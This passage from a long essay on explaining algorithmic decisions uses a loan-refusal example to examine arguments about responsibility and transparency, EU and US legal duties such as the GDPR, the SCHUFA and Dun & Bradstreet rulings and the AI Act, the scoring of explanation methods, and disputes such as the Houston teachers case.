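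To keep costs down, Vredenburgh allows decision-makers to explain a complex model through a simpler rule. Such a rule can mislead. One that only added up the separate effects of debt and job tenure would make the refusal look like a mistake. Vredenburgh recognises this risk, and her answer depends on what is at stake. Where a decision distributes serious harms or things to which people are entitled, her right excludes procedures so opaque that people cannot find out how to meet the rules. Where it distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough. She counts credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, so on her view the lender should probably use a model whose rule it can state.

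In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Vredenburgh's qualifications partly answer this objection. She exempts low-stakes decisions and points out that nobody can use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process.

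### Blame for advice that nobody could check

Another argument is about whether the person who follows the advice can fairly be blamed. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could have known that they were doing wrong and could have done something else. A loan officer who sees only the figure 0.40 cannot tell whether it is wrong, so it would be unfair to blame the officer for following it. But someone has to be answerable for refusing the loan, and if that is the officer, he or she needs an explanation. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related "responsibility gap" for learning machines whose behaviour neither their makers nor their operators can predict.

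The argument relies on a standard view of blame, but its step about the officer proves less than it seems to. Doctors cannot check the chemistry of a blood test. Nobody blames them for a laboratory error they could not detect, but people do blame them for ordering the wrong test or ignoring signs that a result does not fit the patient. An officer who knows why the nurse changed jobs and keeps quiet is partly to blame, with or without an explanation. So are managers who choose a system knowing that their staff cannot assess its advice. Even if the officer is blameless, the lender can still be answerable.

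In practice, the officer may get the blame anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. Like the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the damage, but this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

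A poor explanation could make it easier to blame a person for a model's error without helping them prevent it. Suppose a loan officer has three minutes for each application and must write a report to overrule the model. The lender then adds a screen that lists debt and job tenure as the reasons for each score. If a regulator later finds that a refusal was wrong, the lender can say that the officer saw the reasons and signed, even though the screen gave the officer no more time or authority. An explanation makes it fairer to hold the officer responsible only if it would let them notice the error and they are free to act on it.

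### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. People are often mistaken about their own motives, and the reasons they give afterwards can conceal the real ones. Even judges, who have to give reasons, have wide discretion. For example, appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

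People normally give each other practical reasons, usually a few factors and some idea of how much each one counted. Nobody expects an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should be explained at the same level, for example by telling a driver which habits raised their predicted risk of an accident. They would set the standard for explanation by the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

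Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think one reason people ask more of algorithms is that they wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions (Young, 2022).

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a stricter standard for algorithms is sometimes right. They give the example of the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. The system treated the aircraft as climbing when it was not. This is roughly the kind of reason a person might give, but investigators could not learn from it that the design depended on a single sensor. People can choose and change the design of an algorithm, but not that of a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for how algorithms work than for how brains work, and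 should be able to explain algorithms at the level of design.

They also argue that some models' outputs have no practical reasons behind them. A neural network may combine its inputs into features that match no human concept, such as an arithmetical combination of the colours of several pixels. Any everyday reason given for the output would then be an approximation that might not be faithful to the model.

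The Boeing example is convincing about what investigators need, but Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an affected person should receive. The lender could owe the applicant practical reasons and the regulator an account of the design. The argument about features without human meaning is a more serious objection, because it suggests that some models cannot meet even their modest standard. If a human officer would have to give the applicant a reason, equal treatment counts against using such a model for the same decision.

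Scale may matter too, because one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's applicants, while a faulty model makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling also affects millions, so the relevant factor is the stakes. This is reasonable, but it means that a model that replaces two hundred loan officers will usually face a stricter standard than any one of them did.

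### Accountability without explaining the model

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that an organisation can be accountable without opening up its system, and that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict from the code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned. A loan applicant who understood the published rule could still wonder whether the lender had used it in their case.

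Kroll and colleagues propose designing systems to prove "procedural regularity", which means that the organisation applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case. Cryptography can prove this while keeping the rules secret. Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its table of risks, which works like a sealed envelope: the lender cannot change the contents and nobody else can read them. After the refusal, the lender issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed table and threshold, applied to this applicant's data, lead to a refusal. The proof reveals nothing else about the table or threshold. The applicant can then be confident that nobody singled them out.

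A lender could give the same proof for a terrible rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and describe other techniques for reducing discrimination. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in code. If people who took years out to raise children tend to have shorter job tenure but repay equally well, a table that counts short tenure against applicants will disadvantage them, however consistently the lender applies it.

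In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) look for the justification in how people built and use the model. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can understand, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules make no obvious sense. Binns mentions online lenders who observe whether applicants use capital letters correctly on a form. An applicant could understand this rule and still not know whether it is a fair basis for refusing a loan. Selbst and Barocas warn that people then fall back on intuition, which is least helpful with the unfamiliar patterns that make machine learning valuable.

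They therefore want developers to document what they were trying to achieve, what trade-offs they made, and how staff use the scores. In their example, one creditor automatically rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, while a credit union has a loan officer review every case between 40% and 60%. Both could use the same model, and so could a predatory lender that wanted to find people in underserved communities and charge them higher rates. No explanation of the model would expose that practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes broader record-keeping that covers the technical and organisational parts of a decision, so that someone can later review an individual case or the whole process.

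An outcome audit compares a model's predictions with what later happened. This is hard in lending because once the lender starts refusing everyone with a score of 0.40, it no longer learns whether such people would have repaid. An auditor has to rely on older records or persuade the lender to approve some of these applicants as a test.

A common reply to these proposals is that an individual cannot contest a statistic. Suppose an audit confirms the lender's figure that 40 out of every 100 borrowers with high debt and a short time in the job default. The other 60 repay, but the audit gives the nurse no way to argue for being one of them. To make that argument, the nurse has to know that job tenure counted.

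Statistics can also give individuals grounds for complaint that they could not have discovered from an explanation of their own refusal. If the audit found that only 28 in 100 default, which is below the threshold, everyone the lender had refused in this group would have a complaint. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that people cannot detect discrimination by checking only the decisions about themselves.

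Human review could help the nurse without any explanation of the model, as long as the reviewer decides the case from scratch and asks about the nurse's employment. A reviewer who sees only 0.40 and the threshold will probably refuse the loan again.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people need "evidentiary rights" as well as explanations. These rights would let them verify that the system processed their data correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different inputs would have changed the result. Its analysis of 168 litigated cases found that success was strongly associated with access to evidence, but not with the quality of explanations. The analysis could not fully rule out selection effects. For instance, people with stronger cases may have been more likely to obtain evidence. Evidentiary rights also overlap with explanation, because someone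 who tests different inputs ends up with a counterfactual explanation.

### What a feature attribution would do for the applicant

Suppose the lender's software produces a feature attribution for the refusal. One common rule splits equally any effect that debt and job tenure have only in combination. Of the 0.30 rise in risk, it assigns 0.175 to high debt and 0.125 to short job tenure.

The attribution shows both factors, so the applicant knows to check the employment record as well as the debt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the attribution could also help the lender draft those reasons.

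But the shares are a poor guide to what would change the decision. Subtracting 0.125 from 0.40 suggests that a longer time in the job would have brought the risk down to 0.275, but the true figure is 0.20. If the lender's threshold were 0.25, the applicant would wrongly conclude that staying in the job longer could not bring the risk below it. The attribution also does not justify counting a short time in the job against a nurse. Selbst and Barocas criticise explanations that only help people get a better result next time, because these take the rule for granted and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

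The attribution would probably help the relationship between professional and client most, because it shows the loan officer that tenure affected the score. An officer with the authority to overrule the score can then give the applicant their own reason for overruling or following it.

A regulator would learn little from the attribution, which does not show whether the rule disadvantages parents or that the figure of 0.40 comes from only thirty borrowers. Thousands of attributions might show how heavily the model relies on tenure, but a regulator with access to the model can test that directly. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, consider post hoc explanations of very little value to policymakers who want transparency.

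An odd attribution might prompt the lender to complain to its provider. But to prove that the provider had broken its promises, the lender would need the test results and a record of changes to the model. If the provider also supplied the software that produces the attributions, the lender would be relying on the same company for both the score and the explanation.

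## What laws and regulators require

A lender that refuses an applicant without explaining why may be breaking the law as well as treating the applicant unfairly. Legal duties are a useful standard for judging the explainability gap because they specify who owes an explanation and to whom. These duties differ more than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests, and several changed in 2025 and 2026.

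| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Organisation that controls the data | Person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Lender | Consumer | Clear explanation of the credit assessment | From 20 November 2026 |
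| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Provider | Deployer | Instructions and design that let staff interpret and override outputs | From 2 December 2027 for most systems that advise on decisions about people |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably since 2 August 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Lender | Applicant | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | Since the 1970s |
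| Clinical software test (US) | Software maker | Clinician | A basis for the advice that the clinician can review, if the maker wants to avoid regulation as a device | Since 2016 |
| Model-risk guidance (US and Canada) | Bank | Supervisor | Evidence that it understands and tests its models | US: revised April 2026. Canada: from May 2027 |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller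 relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to ask whether automated decision-making is taking place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The controller normally has a month to reply. A person who gets no adequate answer can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can demand the controller's records and impose fines.

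The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, so scholars argued for years about whether the right existed. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right into their own laws.

The word "solely" is a bigger obstacle for decision support. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that the right to contest in Article 22 is limited to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer weighs the figure of 0.40 against other evidence before refusing, the applicant cannot contest the refusal under Article 22.

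### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by adding a human step at the end of the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

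SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The Hesse data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term and that SCHUFA's process for producing the score was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

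The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, although it knew how it had calculated it. The bank might have to explain it, but would generally not have the information to do so. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. It also makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

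Noguera (2024), in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, writes that companies had assumed a final human step kept them outside Article 22. She expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment too. Its reach is unclear because the Court did not specify how often a business must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A lender whose officers overrule the model in a fifth of cases could argue that Article 22 does not apply. The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker for a lender that builds its own model, because it both holds the information and makes the decision.

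### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

SCHUFA settled who can owe an explanation but left open what it has to contain, which the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more than it already had. The court ruled against it in October 2019, finding that she could not tell how it had arrived at her score from its statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

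The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, saying the company had done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

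CK had reason to want the assessment behind the refusal checked. It had rated her unable to afford €10 a month, although her credit standing was very good according to the information she had received.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the process used. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the controller must provide it however complex the model is.

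The Court also said that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the duty. It reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it. Someone given a page of equations may still be unable to do either.

### A suggestion about counterfactuals

The Court then said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, presents this as part of what controllers must provide, but the Court said only that the Vienna court could accept it.

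Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. The bank can do this without disclosing its algorithm, and the applicant does not need to understand it. The Court did not cite them, but *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, on the Swiss site cdbf.ch, links the Court's suggestion to their article and calls the method a good one.

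The lender in the running example could probably meet the Court's standard with a letter like this: "We used your debt and your time in your current job. Together they put your risk of default at 40%, and our limit is 30%. Your risk would have been 15% with low debt, or 20% with a longer time in the job." A letter that mentioned only the debt would contain a complete counterfactual but would probably not meet the standard, because the applicant could not tell that the lender had also used the employment record.

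The letter does not explain why the limit is 30% or disclose that the 40% figure comes from thirty borrowers. The ruling does not clearly require either disclosure. European data protection authorities go further in their guidelines, which, according to State and colleagues, recommend that controllers explain why they consider each category of data and what statistics they used to build a profile. These recommendations are good practice, so a controller can depart from them without automatically breaking the law.

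### Checking the explanation and protecting trade secrets

Because the explanation must describe what the controller "actually applied", an unfaithful explanation breaches the GDPR, but the Court did not endorse the expert's list or say how closely a simplified explanation must match the model. CK can obtain her own personal data, including the credit profile behind the refusal, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its result differed from the one it had given her. These disclosures would expose an obvious contradiction like the one in her case, but they might not reveal that a plausible explanation was slightly wrong.

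The Court held that a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

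A company can therefore no longer refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model a secret, although a judge may see more of the explanation than the applicant does. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert its members.

### Consumer credit when a person takes part

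Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. This avoids most of the argument about what is "solely" automated. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

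These rules apply from 20 November 2026. They come from a directive, so consumers rely on the national laws that implement it, and national authorities enforce those laws. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

The duty falls on the lender, whereas in SCHUFA the Court placed the GDPR duty on the scoring agency because banks generally lacked the information. A lender that buys its scores therefore needs a contract that entitles it to the factors behind each one. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the terms "logic", "significance" and "effects" remain vague. They could cover anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. The Court's reading of similar words in the GDPR will probably rule out both extremes.

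The directive also limits what lenders may consider. They must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learns that a lender used their social media contacts would therefore have legal grounds to object to the lender's decision rule itself.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts explanation duties on the provider and the deployer of a "high-risk" system. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

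Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers explain the output. Article 14 requires the design to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Neither article gives the applicant any direct rights.

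Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and national market surveillance authorities can check them. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on providers' quality management. Providers still have no official benchmark for how interpretable their systems have to be.

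Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a person makes the decision with the system's support.

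Article 86 has two large exceptions. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so it gives patients no right to an explanation of most diagnostic software. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. This is convincing for loans the directive covers, but Article 86 could still apply to mortgage lending.

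### Whether Article 86 already applies

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline. The law firm Cooley attributes the Annex III delay mainly to the missing standards.

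The amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act, as published in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. For Annex III systems, it postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list, so it keeps the August 2026 date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise notes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates. Many summaries omit this distinction and say only that the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027.

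As worded, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could object that no system can be "high-risk" yet, because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. But Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and lawmakers could have listed it among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. The objection is serious enough that a court may have to decide.

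If Article 86 does apply, then until December 2027 a deployer must give people explanations even though its provider does not yet have to give it the information required by Article 13. The amendment also postponed the deployer's separate duty, under Article 26, to tell people that it used a high-risk system in a decision about them, so a rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation without any way of knowing about it.

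### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a consumer of a refusal. It must either state the reasons or say that the consumer can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person, a model or both made the decision.

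A lender's reasons for denying credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary to Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says the lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

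The lender in the running example could comply with the US rule by naming excessive debt and length of employment. The applicant would then know to check the employment record, but not that changing either fact would have been enough for approval. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, European law probably requires more detail about the procedure. The US rule has the advantage that applicants do not have to prove the decision was automated.

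The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. These comparisons work well for a traditional scorecard that adds up points for each factor. In the lender's table, however, short job tenure adds 0.05 to the risk for someone with low debt and 0.20 for someone with high debt, so job tenure has no single score to compare.

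In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Regulators can enforce it, and applicants can sue for damages.

### Clinical software and the FDA

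US law regulates some medical software less strictly if it explains its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its maker does not need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support a health care professional and let that person "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however well it explains its output.

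The FDA's guidance recommends that makers meet this test by giving a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, underlying logic, development data and validation results, and by pointing out relevant patient information that is missing. Much of this describes the system as a whole, and the clinician need not be able to retrace every calculation. The FDA is sceptical that software for urgent decisions can meet the test, because a clinician may have no time to review anything.

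In January 2026 the agency relaxed the guidance for software that offers a single recommendation. It now generally does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Makers judge for themselves whether their software passes the test, although the FDA can disagree and treat the product as an unauthorised device. Software that fails, including a black box, can still be sold as a regulated device if the FDA is satisfied with the evidence that it is safe and effective. The test does not give patients a right to an explanation.

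### Model-risk guidance for banks

Bank supervisors want a bank to understand its models because a bad one can cause large losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the standard US guidance in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the model, and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. If a vendor withheld details, the bank was to rely more on testing how the model's outputs responded to different inputs and on comparing those outputs with real outcomes.

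In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced this guidance with a revised version that puts more weight on matching the checks to each bank's size and each model's importance. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, expressly covers AI models, and includes explainability among the matters institutions should consider.

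Examiners assess compliance by reviewing a bank's model inventory, documentation and validation reports. A validator who followed this guidance should notice that the lender's figure of 0.40 depends on thirty borrowers. The applicant would never see the validator's report, and the bank could fully satisfy its supervisor while sending applicants letters they cannot use.

### Whether explanation methods meet the duties

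Laws rarely name a technique, so developers have to work out which kind of explanation would comply. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They translated each provision into technical properties. For Article 86, the properties were faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and the explanation had to cover an individual decision after it was made. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1, and averaged them, giving half weight to properties that the Act only partly requires.

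For Article 86, their ratings and formula give these results for three well-known methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (feature attribution) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE (counterfactual) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME (local surrogate) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP came first overall. It uses the game theory rule that split the lender's rise in risk between debt and job tenure. DiCE lost points mainly because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. The ranking did not change when Sovrano and colleagues raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

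The researchers warn that the scores do not prove compliance. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and although the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature, they are still expert judgements. The sensitivity test varied only the legal weights. The scores also leave out whether an affected person could use the explanation. SHAP gets the top mark for faithfulness, but its figures can still mislead an applicant about what would change the decision. The Court of Justice thought that information about what would change the decision might be adequate under the GDPR. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the deployer's procedure, which no method on the list can provide.

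State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a fictional automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

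The study had few participants, and the researchers selected them for their expertise, so it provides little evidence of how common these views are among lawyers. Still, these specialists in AI and law had difficulty with explanations that ordinary borrowers might receive. The study covered only the GDPR.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, covers more areas of law, including data protection, company directors' duties and product liability. It concludes that each area calls for different properties in an explanation and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main weaknesses it identifies are in making explanations correct and in indicating how certain they are. Treating each area separately seems more realistic than looking for one method that satisfies every law. A director who has to justify buying a model needs to know how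 reliable its explanations are, while a borrower mostly needs a few accurate facts.

Górski makes a more fundamental criticism. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company formally complies with its transparency duties while the consumer learns nothing useful. He thinks even the full source code would not help a consumer. He argues that existing law should be read as requiring a justification that connects the facts of the case, the relevant law and the contract in a chain of argument. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness but cannot simply write that the expert decided the case.

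The criticism is fair against a letter full of weights and formulas, which the Court of Justice has already said would not be enough. It is less fair against a good counterfactual. Górski himself distinguishes counterfactuals that people can act on from those they cannot. An older applicant who learns that the bank would have approved them at the age of 50 cannot act on that, but may have found evidence of age discrimination.

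His evidence is also indirect, because it comes largely from studies in which legal professionals struggled with technical explanations, such as text with the influential words highlighted. It does not measure what borrowers learn from a plain letter. As a reading of current law, his proposal goes beyond the text of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the assessment and its effects but does not clearly require them to defend their rule. The nurse can use Article 18(8) to find out that job tenure counted and to ask for a review. It is still unclear whether the lender must then show that it is reasonable to count tenure against someone who has just moved between hospitals.

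## Disputes over decisions that could not be explained

In the best-known legal disputes over unexplained decisions, the main obstacle has often been that an organisation kept the model secret, the records behind it were missing or wrong, or the rule itself was unlawful. It has rarely been that the model was too complex to understand.

Court files and inquiry reports are good evidence of how the harm comes about, because judges and commissioners can demand documents that researchers never see. But they are a poor guide to how common the harm is, because most decisions are never challenged. To challenge one, a person has to know that a system played a part, suspect that it was wrong and find a lawyer.

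| Case | What the system produced | Main obstacle to an explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | Rating of a teacher's effect on test scores | Vendor's secrecy | Settlement, 2017 |
| *State v. Loomis* | Scores for the risk of reoffending | Developer's secrecy | Sentence upheld, 2016 |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Annual care budget | Faulty records, and secrecy | Violation found, 2016 |
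| SyRI | Reports naming people to investigate for fraud | State secrecy | Legislation struck down, 2020 |
| Robodebt | Alleged welfare debts | Unlawful rule | Refunds and settlements |
| nH Predict | Predicted length of care | Alleged secrecy | Two claims allowed to proceed, 2025 |
| Workday | Screening of job applicants | Alleged secrecy | Group claim provisionally allowed, 2025 |

### Teachers in Houston

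Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A teacher at −1.99 was rated "below" average and one at −2.01 "well below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

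The teachers wanted the algorithms and data needed to check their scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), they got a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students with the share of teaching credited to them. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the results. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores.

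Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. He let their claim of unfair procedure go forward without finally deciding whether the district had violated the Constitution. He rejected their other claims, including that using the scores was irrational. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

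Smith wrote that when a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The settlement took the same approach. According to the union's press release, reposted by Ravitch (2017) in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. The teachers' union AFT reports that the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals.

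A feature attribution could have helped a teacher notice an error such as a student wrongly assigned to their class, but not errors in other teachers' data, which could also affect the score. Full access to the code and data would have resolved the procedural complaint, but a teacher whose low score was correctly calculated could still have lost their job.

### Sentencing Eric Loomis

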